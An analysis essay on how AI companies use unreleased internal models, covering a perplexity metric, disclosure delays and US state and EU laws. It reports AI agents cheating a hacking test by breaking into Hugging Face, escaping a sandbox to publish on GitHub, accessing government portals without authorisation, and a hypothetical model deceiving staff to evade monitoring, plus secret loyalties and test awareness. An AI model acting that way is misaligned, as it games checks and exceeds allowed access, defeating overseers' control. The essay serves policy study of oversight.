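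If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a log-perplexity of 0.99 gives a perplexity of e^0.99, or about 2.7. The model's uncertainty is then equivalent to a choice among about 2.7 equally likely tokens.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.3 | 44% |
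| OpenAI model that began producing major mathematical results | About 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Next range in which Pachocki expects new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50–51% |

Pachocki argues that new abilities have appeared as the score improved, even though the differences look small. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could usefully reason step by step. Models scoring below 0.8 made large advances in hacking and mathematics. He didn't predict which abilities would appear in the next range, and warned that OpenAI might not yet be testing for them. He thinks that as soon as 2027, AI could produce a rush of discoveries in pre-training like the one it produced in mathematics.

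OpenAI's graph also puts an internal model that nobody outside the company could use on the same scale as its products, which gives outsiders a rare direct look at its internal lead. Zvi writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the graph shows a large improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the next internal model. Pachocki attributes most of the steep improvement in 2026 to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation.

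An internal model could be much better despite a small gap on this scale, because perplexity leaves out improvements from later training. Zvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, though GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and is much more capable. He also relays a concern that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between models, which might distort the older comparisons. Pachocki agrees that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Google DeepMind researchers add that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

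Comparing companies is harder still, since most use different tokenizers and test data. Microsoft could publish a comparable figure only because it uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had access to OpenAI's test set. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* noted that other laboratories' scores weren't available when the essay appeared. Zvi urged Anthropic to publish its own scores, but thought securities law might prevent this until 14 December, when the quiet period after its share listing ends.

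Pachocki wants companies to agree on limits tied to perplexity and other measures, and to cross each limit only after reaching a set milestone in monitoring AI. He also wants them to agree on how to test more advanced models, and what to disclose about them, by the time anyone first uses them. The rules would then cover internal use from the first day, whereas companies usually publish a system card at release. This is only a proposal so far. Pachocki has not named a first limit or a date, and Exame stresses that no company has committed to stopping.

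### How long the public waited

Three incidents at OpenAI give some idea of how quickly outsiders learn that an internal model or AI agent has caused trouble. In one, models cheated on a test of hacking ability by breaking into Hugging Face, which held the answers. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the intrusion to 11–13 July. Transformer describes the models as versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both without their usual guardrails.

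| Incident | Event | Discovery | Public disclosure | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | 11–13 July | Hugging Face knew by 16 July; OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI on 21 July | 3 days after the attack ended; 8 days for OpenAI's account |
| GitHub posting | By about 11 May | OpenAI gives no date, but says it closed the post quickly | 20 July | At least 10 weeks |
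| Australian Medicare portal | Axadle gives no date | Axadle gives no date | Public by 28 September, when OpenAI apologised | Unknown |

The date of the GitHub post comes from Transformer's estimate that OpenAI disclosed the incident at least ten weeks after it happened. If that is right, the incident had probably already happened when OpenAI celebrated the model's mathematics in May without mentioning any misbehaviour. Other competitors saw the post before OpenAI closed it, and several used the method in record-breaking entries. They knew that an OpenAI model had found a good technique, but could not have known that it had broken out of its sandbox to publish it.

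In the Australian case, OpenAI's systems accessed government websites without authorisation, including a portal for health statistics. The company apologised for not keeping the affected agencies informed. According to Axadle, it had planned to give them a full account after its investigation, but conceded that it should have shared "preliminary findings sooner". Waiting for a full account protects a company from publishing mistakes, but also lets it decide when the investigation is over.

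OpenAI was quicker to disclose a pause in September. According to Infobae, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after an internal system had exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. NPR reported the pause on 29 September, while it was still in force. By then OpenAI was already under pressure over the July attack and the government websites.

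According to the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic staff began to use the model on 24 February. The company therefore disclosed the misbehaviour it found during that use within about six weeks.

These cases are too few to establish a typical delay. But Hugging Face was the target of an attack and could announce it without OpenAI's permission, while nobody outside OpenAI knew enough to report the GitHub incident. Outsiders would have even less to notice if an insider quietly asked an internal model for help with a political plot, because the model would be doing what its user wanted.

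### Rules for the people inside

Companies write far more about models disobeying instructions than about people misusing them. For example, OpenAI's new monitor can pause a session and alert the user when a model appears to be bypassing a restriction. The user may let the work continue if the alarm was false. This is a sensible way to protect honest employees from a model that exceeds its limits, but a dishonest employee could tell the model to continue. In its July post, OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone else receives the alert. OpenAI also doesn't say how many people had access to the model, how senior they were, or what would happen if one of them deliberately misused it.

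The companies give some information about versions without refusals. Anthropic made a "helpful only" version of Mythos Preview and used it to test biological risks. Outside experts tried to get dangerous help from it, and people with doctorates in biology took part in a trial measuring how much it improved their plans. OpenAI used versions without guardrails in the hacking test that led to the Hugging Face attack. Researchers need such versions because they can't measure how much a model knows if it refuses every dangerous question. But the companies explain only what the versions were for. They don't say whether a chief executive could get a copy for private use, or whether anyone would review the logs afterwards.

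Company leaders also make the final decision on many safety matters. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, which the leadership can approve or reject. A board committee oversees those decisions, according to OpenAI's framework. At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision on how a new model changes the risk assessment. These arrangements could restrain a reckless research team more easily than they could restrain the leadership. At OpenAI, restraining the leadership depends on whether the board committee learns of a problem and is willing to act.

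Neither company's list of alignment tests gives much reassurance about secret loyalties. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* names five kinds of failure covered in the GPT-6.2 system cards:

- getting round restrictions
- misleading users
- taking improper actions, such as destroying or exposing data
- carrying out unauthorised requests from other AI agents
- breaking the company's rules for model behaviour

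The tests OpenAI lists don't include one for secret loyalty, although the company presents the list as a selection. Some of these tests might still catch a crude loyalty, for example if the model lied to a user to protect whoever it secretly served. A subtler loyalty that affected the model's behaviour only at critical moments might go undetected.

Anthropic's search for coherent hidden goals in Mythos Preview comes closer to a test for secret loyalty, since a secret loyalty would be such a goal. The company found no significant evidence of coherent misaligned goals. This is evidence against a clumsy attempt to plant a loyalty, but much weaker evidence against an attempt by insiders who knew the tests and could train the model to pass them. Anthropic also tested whether the model could hide a secret password or take a chosen action only very rarely, because a secretly loyal model would need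 abilities like these to avoid detection.

A model can also change its behaviour when it recognises a test. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal workings and found signs in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests that the model privately considered whether it was being tested. Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. In an OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about how a test worked ignored warnings more often in tests than in comparable real use. The models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so OpenAI considers such tests useful for comparing models. A model that was secretly loyal to one person would have a particular reason to behave well whenever it suspected a test.

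## Which laws cover models that are never released?

Most of what outsiders know about internal models comes from companies that chose to publish it, but a few laws now limit that choice. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, but it is unclear whether it covers a model that only its developer uses. The US Congress has not passed a comparable law.

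### What the statutes require

The first of the state laws was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a briefing by the law firm Wiley. The original version determined which companies it covered by their computing costs. The amendments used a revenue threshold instead, lowered the penalties and created an oversight office, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). The rewritten Act, contained in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats much of SB 53 word for word. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier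 AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the three laws as versions of a single template.

All three apply to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 calculations. The duties to report on internal use apply to large developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The threshold for models is based on the amount of calculation used in training, not on what the model can do. By the estimate given earlier, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about 6 × 10^24 calculations, roughly a seventeenth of the threshold. A company could use a model trained with that many calculations internally without having to report on it.

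Each state law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. When companies deploy a model, they must publish a transparency report that includes summaries of their risk assessments. They don't have to publish one for a model they only use internally. Separate provisions cover internal use, and the information companies disclose under them is mostly confidential.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
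|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | 2 August 2025 for general-purpose models |
| Who reports on internal use | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Large frontier developers | Providers of models with systemic risk; the Code applies to its signatories |
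| Trigger | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Same | Same | Disputed |
| What they report | A summary of the assessment | Same | Same | A general safety framework and serious incidents; a detailed Model Report if the model counts as placed on the market |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency management agency | The European Commission's AI Office |
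| How often | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the company sets | Every three months, or another schedule the office accepts | Every three months, or another schedule the agency accepts | When the provider judges that a change is material |
| Does the public see it? | No, only a general framework | No, only a general framework | No, but a redacted audit report from 2028 | Summaries at most |
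| Deadline for critical incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Depends on the kind of incident |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The state laws require "a summary of any assessment", so regulators don't automatically receive the tests behind it, and a company that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise. SB 53 partly closes this loophole by also requiring large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess the risks of internal use. The attorney general can seek a penalty if a developer doesn't follow its framework. In Illinois, the framework and audit requirements take effect in 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The bill gives no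 separate date for the internal-use summaries, so they appear to start with the rest of the law in 2027.

California lets a company replace the three-month schedule by notifying the state in writing, while New York and Illinois must approve any change. New York's office can also write further reporting rules and may share internal-use summaries with other government bodies. The California Legislature allowed officials to share incident reports and employees' reports but didn't mention the summaries.

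All three states exempt the summaries from public-records requests. New York's exemption cites section 1421 of the Act, although the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422. This looks like a drafting error, but it might let a journalist argue that the exemption doesn't cover the summaries.

The state penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that meets the $500 million threshold. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, the maximum fine under Article 101 of the EU AI Act would be $300 million.

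### Does the EU AI Act reach an internal model?

Whether the EU AI Act covers unreleased models is disputed, partly because the Act distinguishes AI systems from the models inside them. It applies to a provider that puts an AI system into service, which under Article 3(11) includes supplying it "for own use". Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) argues that a company can meet this definition when it gives its own staff a system built on an unreleased model. For general-purpose models, however, Article 2(1)(a) mentions only placing them on the market. A company that never offered its model to anyone could argue that it hasn't done so.

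In response, Apollo cites Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, which says a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Companies usually have to connect an internal model to tools, code and permissions before it can do much work, so most internal models in serious use would qualify.

The recital also supports the opposite reading, because it excludes a developer's own model when the developer uses it for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. But under the same recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American threshold, so the exclusion probably wouldn't help a frontier company. There is still some room for argument,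 because recitals guide interpretation and can't create a duty by themselves.

The Act's research exemptions also pose a problem for Apollo's reading. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. Apollo takes this to mean the period before any deployment, internal or external. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company develops and puts into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. This second exemption is a more serious problem, because companies use internal models heavily for research.

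Apollo considers the exemption narrow because of the word "sole" and because the Act elsewhere separates scientific research from research aimed at a product. It borrows a definition of scientific research from EU chemicals law: work done under controlled conditions, at laboratory scale, that isn't meant to develop a product. Under that definition, a model that simulates how a fruit fly walks and flies would be exempt, but one that helps build the next commercial model wouldn't. Apollo accepts that the Commission may choose a broader definition.

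Kwon and Casper reach much the same conclusion, but they rely on Apollo's memorandum, so their agreement isn't independent support. Apollo's argument is stronger where an internal model helps to build products, but Apollo says the question is open. A company could also avoid much of the dispute by keeping the system, and anything it produces, away from its European staff and business.

Even if Apollo is right, the AI Office might not learn much. According to Kwon and Casper, it would mainly get a company's Safety and Security Framework for an internal-only system, which describes the company's processes in general terms. The Code of Practice requires the detailed Model Report only when a company places a model on the market. But Kwon and Casper's conclusion seems to conflict with their own use of Recital 97, because if building a model into an internal system counts as placing it on the market,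 it should also trigger the Model Report.

### Three gaps, and what has changed since January 2026

In January 2026, Kwon and Casper compared SB 53, the RAISE Act, the EU rules and a proposed federal law. They identified three gaps: the scope is unclear, assessments are fixed while the systems keep changing, and regulators can't ask about a model unless they know it exists.

Kwon and Casper's main complaint about the scope of the state laws is that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act defines "extensively". A company's framework must explain how it reviews risks before it deploys a model or decides to "use it extensively internally". The word could refer to the number of users, the hours of use or how much the company depends on the model's work. Kwon and Casper treat extensive use as the threshold at which the duties on internal use begin. This overstates the problem a little, because the quarterly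 summaries cover risks from any amount of internal use.

Illinois has since copied the undefined word into its own law. New York's office could define the word by regulation, but the Act doesn't require it to. Kwon and Casper suggest that legislators could instead look at what a model does, such as whether it can reach sensitive infrastructure or works with reduced safeguards. They also consider a limit on the total computing power used to run it, which would be easier to verify but might cover harmless systems and miss dangerous ones.

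Kwon and Casper illustrate the problem with fixed assessments by imagining a system that its developer assesses in January. The developer trains it further every day in February and connects it to new tools. By March the system may be far more capable, although no single change seemed important enough to report. The developer decides which changes are substantial. The text of the EU Code is better because it lists events that should prompt a new assessment, such as access to additional tools or more computing power. But the provider still decides whether it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its earlier safety case no longer holds.

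Nothing since January has closed this gap, and Illinois adopted the same three-month schedule. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. That period could fit between two quarterly summaries, so SB 53 might not have required Anthropic to tell California about the model before announcing it publicly. The summaries are confidential, so outsiders can't check what Anthropic sent.

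States have made more progress on helping regulators identify which developers to question. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that New York has opened a portal where large developers must register by 1 January 2027. Illinois requires a similar filing. Companies must give their addresses, major owners and contacts, but don't have to list their internal models. New York has also set up a research centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI independently and help the new oversight office review companies' frameworks. The New York State Senate gave neither the centre nor the office an express right to test an unreleased model.

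The largest change is the Illinois audit requirement. In January, Kwon and Casper found no independent way to verify what companies told California or New York. From 2028, large developers must hire an auditor each year to check their compliance with the Illinois law, including its provisions on internal use. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted documents and anything else reasonably necessary, but the company may ban copying or require the auditor to work on its premises. The company then has 30 days to publish a redacted report.

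The Illinois General Assembly designed the audit to check compliance. An auditor could confirm that a company had assessed its internal models and sent the summaries on time without publishing anything about what the models can do. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify as auditors at first, because financial auditors lack expertise in AI safety and safety researchers lack experience with formal audits.

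### Federal proposals and voluntary schemes

The proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would give the federal government much more direct access. The Department of Energy could ask a developer for its code, training data and weights, whether or not the developer had released the model. But the bill's main sanction is a ban on deploying a model that doesn't comply, and it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so the ban wouldn't deter a company that wanted to keep its model internal. Kwon and Casper add that the department couldn't ask for material from a company it didn't know was covered. A register like New York's would solve part of that problem.

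Another federal bill could weaken the state laws. The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would bar states from imposing requirements for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). But according to Trahan's explanation of the bill, dated 19 November, more protective state laws would stand, so its effect on the laws in California, New York and Illinois is unclear.

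Tam's guide for AI developers and their business partners, *United States*, notes that several bipartisan proposals in Congress would require audits, incident reports or tests before deployment, but none has become law. Bills that haven't passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will then control both chambers, but the party hasn't settled how it will handle AI.

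For now the federal government relies on voluntary measures. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). These could be useful inside a company, but the accord gives outsiders no legal right to information about an internal model.

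California passed two laws on auditors in 2026, but neither requires AI companies to get an audit. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, explains that SB 813 creates a voluntary class of auditors with government credentials. If someone sues an audited company over harm from its AI, the audit is relevant to the company's liability but doesn't settle it. The state must set criteria for these auditors by May 2027. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register from 2029 and sets standards for their independence and reports.

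In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up this work and to consider mandatory verification, embedded auditors and kill switches. California published its recommendations on 18 November. They include safety standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). They need legislation to take effect.

### Six months with an unreleased model

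Suppose a large developer in San Francisco has offices in New York, Chicago and Paris. On 4 January 2027 it lets all its staff use a new model, trained with more than 10^26 calculations. The model is still unreleased on 30 June. On 2 March employees find that the model has deceived them to evade the company's monitoring, and the company accepts that this is a critical safety incident. It sends its quarterly summaries at the end of March and June.

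| Date in 2027 | What American law requires the company to report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| By 1 January | Its identity, addresses, major owners and contacts | New York and Illinois |
| 4 January | Nothing about the new model | Nobody |
| 5 March | The incident | New York; the Illinois agency and attorney general |
| 17 March | The incident | California |
| 31 March | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | All three states |
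| 30 June | A further summary | All three states |

If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company would have to tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The public would not be told directly, but California and New York would include the incident in anonymised, aggregated reports at the beginning of 2028, and Illinois would do the same by January 2029. Without an incident, the states might first hear of the model at the end of March, 12 weeks after staff began to use it. The statutes don't expressly require the summary to include the model's name or the number of people using it. The federal government would receive information only if the company volunteered it.

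In Europe, the answer depends on whether the Act covers internal use, which is disputed. On Apollo's reading, the Act would apply from 4 January, when the Paris staff got access. Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet the systemic-risk threshold, so the notice might already have been due during training. If the company had signed the Code, it would also have to give the AI Office its safety framework, report serious incidents and perhaps supply a full Model Report. If Apollo is wrong, the company could wait until it placed the model on the market.

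A year earlier, the states would have received even less information. From January to June 2026, only one of the three states' laws was in effect, California's SB 53. California would have received the summaries and the incident report, but SB 53 has no register of developers.

### Who may speak up

Employees could report problems that these scheduled reports leave out. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who reports a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with power to investigate. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing anyway.

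Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for complaints and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Officers and directors see the complaints at least once a quarter, except that none of them is shown a complaint that accuses them personally. This exception could matter a great deal if the complaint is about the chief executive, though it doesn't stop a colleague from passing the complaint on to them.

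A weakness of California's AI law is that its whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. An engineer who received a strange order to retrain a model might not qualify.

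Other employees still have California's general protection for people who report violations of the law. This would help someone who found evidence of a planned coup, but it might not help someone who knew only that the chief executive had a private helpful-only model and had switched off its logs, because that might not break the company's published framework or any other rule.

Illinois uses the same narrow definition but also lets employees report to its emergency management agency. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. Connecticut's law is narrower than the other three, but Tam notes that it concentrates on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection.

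### Would a power grab count as a catastrophe?

The three states share a definition of catastrophic risk, and it fits a power grab poorly. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do at least one of the following:

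- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

A bloodless takeover wouldn't meet this definition, even if it permanently ended democratic government. If an executive used an internal model to plan a constitutional manoeuvre, blackmail legislators or win over officers, there might be no mass casualties or property damage.

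A violent coup could meet the casualty threshold and still fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk. A cyberattack counts only if it lacks meaningful human oversight, so it might not count if an executive personally directed the model while it broke into military computers. The more closely the executive supervised the model, the weaker the case for counting the attack would be. A model's help with a biological weapon would count regardless of who gave the orders.

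The definition best fits a secret loyalty in military AI. If an army's AI systems ignored its officers and killed more than 50 people on behalf of a company executive, they would have evaded the control of their user, the army. A developer that foresaw this risk should therefore include it in its assessment. But if the loyalty were deliberate, the company would have to report its own leaders.

The incident rules are also ambiguous about who counts as the developer. A company must report a model that deceives "the frontier developer" to get around the developer's controls, if the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk. If a model deceived the safety team on the chief executive's orders, the company's lawyers could argue that it had obeyed the developer.

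The state laws may not cover preparations for a coup by a head of state, because they exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from catastrophic risk. The coup itself would be unlawful, but the government might lawfully buy robots that obey the president long before he misused them. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body.

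The EU's definition of systemic risk is wider. It includes foreseeable harm to public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and Recital 110 mentions democratic processes, so even a bloodless takeover could qualify. But the harm must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, a test poorly suited to a model that never leaves its developer. The Code names four risks that signatories must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. An insider might use any of these to gain power, but the list doesn't include a seizure of power by the company's leaders.

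The provision closest to the problem is in the state rules on company frameworks, which require a large developer to describe how it protects unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This would cover a rogue engineer who secretly retrained a model, but if the chief executive ordered the retraining, the company could call it authorised.

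## What should companies disclose about internal use, and to whom?

The state laws require large developers to summarise their assessments of the risks of internal use, but let them decide most of what the summaries contain. Since early 2025, researchers have been proposing what a useful report would include. Their lists have become long and specific, but deal mostly with AI systems misbehaving and much less with people misusing them.

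### How the proposals developed

At the start of 2025, many companies' safety policies centred on testing a model before its public release. That January, METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that this approach suits cars, toys and medical devices, which mainly endanger the people who use them. A powerful model can endanger people who don't use it while it is still inside the company, because someone might steal it, an employee might misuse it, or the model might pursue goals of its own. METR compared such models to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which need strong security long before anyone uses them.

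METR asked companies to test for dangerous capabilities before wide internal use and to monitor that use closely. It also wanted them to publish their policies for deciding when to build larger models, disclosing dangerous capabilities and limiting risks from internal use. The public has a practical reason to know what unreleased models can do. If people know that a private image generator can produce extremely realistic pictures of anything, they can be more suspicious of the pictures they see.

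Others soon asked for regular reports as well as published policies. Charnock and colleagues credit this idea to Stix and colleagues, among others, who also wanted outside evaluations or oversight bodies. Acharya and Delaney, in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* (2025), supported both ideas but approached the subject from a security perspective. They argued that internal systems may be well ahead of public ones in AI research, hacking and biotechnology, which makes them attractive to foreign governments. They also thought companies' defences were probably too weak. In April 2025 Forethought asked for information that would help outsiders prevent a coup.

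By 2026 researchers were working out what companies could measure. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, proposed 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and whether people can still oversee it. They rated each one by how hard it would be to collect and how sensitive it would be to share. One of the easiest is the share of research spending that goes on computing:

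Computing share = computing costs for research ÷ total research spending × 100

Chan and colleagues want companies to track several measures together, including the number of researchers on each team and a list of what AI systems may do without human approval, because a single measure can be ambiguous. For example, suppose a company spends $6 billion on computing for research one year and $2 billion on staff and everything else, then $9 billion and $1 billion the next. Computing's share of spending rises from 75% to 90%. That might mean AI is replacing researchers, or only that the company is training larger models or paying more for chips.

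Anthropic and OpenAI now report some figures of this kind, such as staff productivity. But according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), neither has proposed a level at which the figures would trigger limits. Anthropic's statement that Claude leads 26% of its AI research is informative, but readers can't tell what the company would do if the share reached 50%.

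*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, April 2026) recommends that companies argue separately that their models are unlikely to cause serious harm and that their staff are unlikely to do so. Each argument covers means, motive and opportunity. For staff, the company would explain how much more a malicious insider could do with the internal model than with public ones, how it vets people, and what would stop or expose someone who tried to misuse the model.

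### Fifteen questions for a company

Charnock and colleagues turned earlier work into 15 questions, which they sorted into four categories.

In answer to the questions about **capabilities**, a company would report how its internal models are related to its released ones and how they score on a few public tests of skills needed for AI research. One suggested test is RE-Bench, which compares AI agents with human experts on research engineering. The company would also report the share of its internal computing used to run internal models, averaged over the previous month, and describe any large differences between internal and public models, such as a jump in hacking ability.

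Under **usage**, companies would list the kinds of tasks they give the models and say whether these tasks typically run for seconds, minutes, hours or days without human steering. They would also report what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how the expert does so.

The **safety mitigations** category covers safeguards, such as logs and monitoring software, and the company's attempts to defeat them. Companies would disclose, for example, whether anyone has tried to train the model to fool its monitors consistently. They would also report scores from tests of misaligned behaviour and of how well people can follow the model's reasoning.

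In the **governance** category, companies would name the uses they prohibit, which might include letting a model change its own weights. They would describe the rules for staff, the channels for reporting incidents, the model behaviours they watch for and how they plan to respond to them. They would say how often they review these arrangements, roughly how many people have access and how senior those people are.

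Some of this information is sensitive or takes work to collect, so Charnock and colleagues put four questions first, one from each category:

1. Which worrying model behaviours does the company monitor, and how will it respond to them?
2. How do the internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models?
3. What safeguards apply to the internal models?
4. What proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and by what method?

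They chose these questions because they expect the answers to be very useful and to place little burden on companies. Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies may already call for some of this information. The answer to the fourth question could show where errors or sabotage might pass into the next model. A later version of that question might also cover the defects found. They suggest that information about defects may belong only in private reports to regulators, because it could expose gaps in oversight.

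Charnock and colleagues considered asking how long each internal model had been in use, but gave this a lower priority than the model's tasks and its freedom to act. That ranking is reasonable for preventing accidents. But for anyone worried about exclusive access, the date when staff first got a model is one of the most useful facts a company could disclose. It shows how long outsiders have been without the model, and reporting it would take only one line.

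### When to report, and who should read it

A company could add a section on internal use to each system card. This would be convenient, but the section would appear only when the company released a model, and might omit work unrelated to that model. Charnock and colleagues prefer a separate report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of internal models changes significantly. A fixed schedule is easier to enforce, while reports on significant changes are more informative but depend on the company to notice and admit that a change has occurred.

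Delaney and colleagues propose a more precise trigger for disclosure. A company would write a safety case, a structured argument that its internal use is acceptably safe. If a new model seriously undermined that argument, the company would have 14 days to send regulators a full update. The rule covers any system that is riskier than everything the company has released, either because it is more capable, because it has fewer safeguards, or because its training makes misalignment harder to rule out. A helpful-only version would therefore be covered even if it were no more capable than the released product.

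Claude Mythos Preview shows how much the reporting trigger matters. The six weeks of internal use before Anthropic announced the model could have fallen between two quarterly reports. If a report had been due within 14 days of first internal use, regulators would have had it by about 10 March 2026, four weeks before the announcement.

Delaney and colleagues don't think a new system prompt alone brings a model into scope. This spares companies from reporting hundreds of trivial edits, but it also means that an edit instructing the model to serve the chief executive wouldn't trigger disclosure on its own.

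Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing a general report and giving regulators and trusted evaluators more detail in private reports. Delaney and colleagues would put everything about insiders in a separate confidential annex, since a description of how a company vets staff and monitors access could help a malicious employee avoid detection. Companies rarely publish security test results for the same reason.

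Forethought would ideally have companies make everything public. Where that is too dangerous, it wants them to inform many of their employees, officials in the executive branch, legislators from all major parties, and expert bodies such as independent auditors. This wider audience matters if the person seizing power is a head of state. A confidential report to an agency he controls would show him which company had the most useful model and might alert nobody else. Opposition legislators would have a reason to act on the same report, and employees could recognise a false statement about their own work.

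### The rules that internal models follow

In its summary, Forethought asks companies to share what their models can do, the rules they train the models to follow, and how they use computing power. Its fuller list adds each company's safeguards against coups and its own assessment of the risk.

The second item refers to a model spec, a document that sets out how a model should behave. The spec for an internal model matters at least as much as the one for a product. Customers can compare a product's behaviour with its published rules and complain if the two don't match. But an executive who wanted to plant a secret loyalty would ask the internal model that writes its successor's training code, and that model may follow different rules from the product's.

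A research model whose only rule was to obey legal instructions might agree to plant a secret loyalty, so Forethought wants such models to have a specific rule against helping anyone do this or bypass the company's security. Someone who reads only the product's spec can't tell whether the research model has this rule.

Forethought proposes that companies give the full spec for a research model to several outside parties and publish a redacted version. It also wants companies to report how well their models follow the spec, because a good rule is little use if the model ignores it. Publication would put pressure on a company whose rules put one person's wishes first, but it wouldn't expose a model's secret loyalty, because nobody would write that in the spec.

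Companies' disclosures about computing power should include who is using AI systems, for what purpose and how much computing power they use. This could reveal an unexplained training run or a very large project for a few people. An executive who only asked a model for political advice would use too little computing power to stand out. For such cases, Forethought suggests that models alert independent parties when someone asks for help with a coup. That would work only on versions that have the alert, and a plotter would look for a version without it.

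### Objections to disclosure

Companies have commercial reasons to disclose little. Describing how an internal model relates to a released one might reveal a new training run long before launch, and a list of tasks might give competitors ideas. Charnock and colleagues respond that companies can publish rounded figures and general descriptions, show the details to regulators or auditors, and make them public after a short delay. Companies already publish some of this information voluntarily, such as Anthropic's fourfold productivity figure. This seems a good solution for most trade secrets. A delay is more harmful when the secret is the existence of a much stronger model, because the company has exclusive access to the model during that time. In that case, companies should at least tell regulators immediately.

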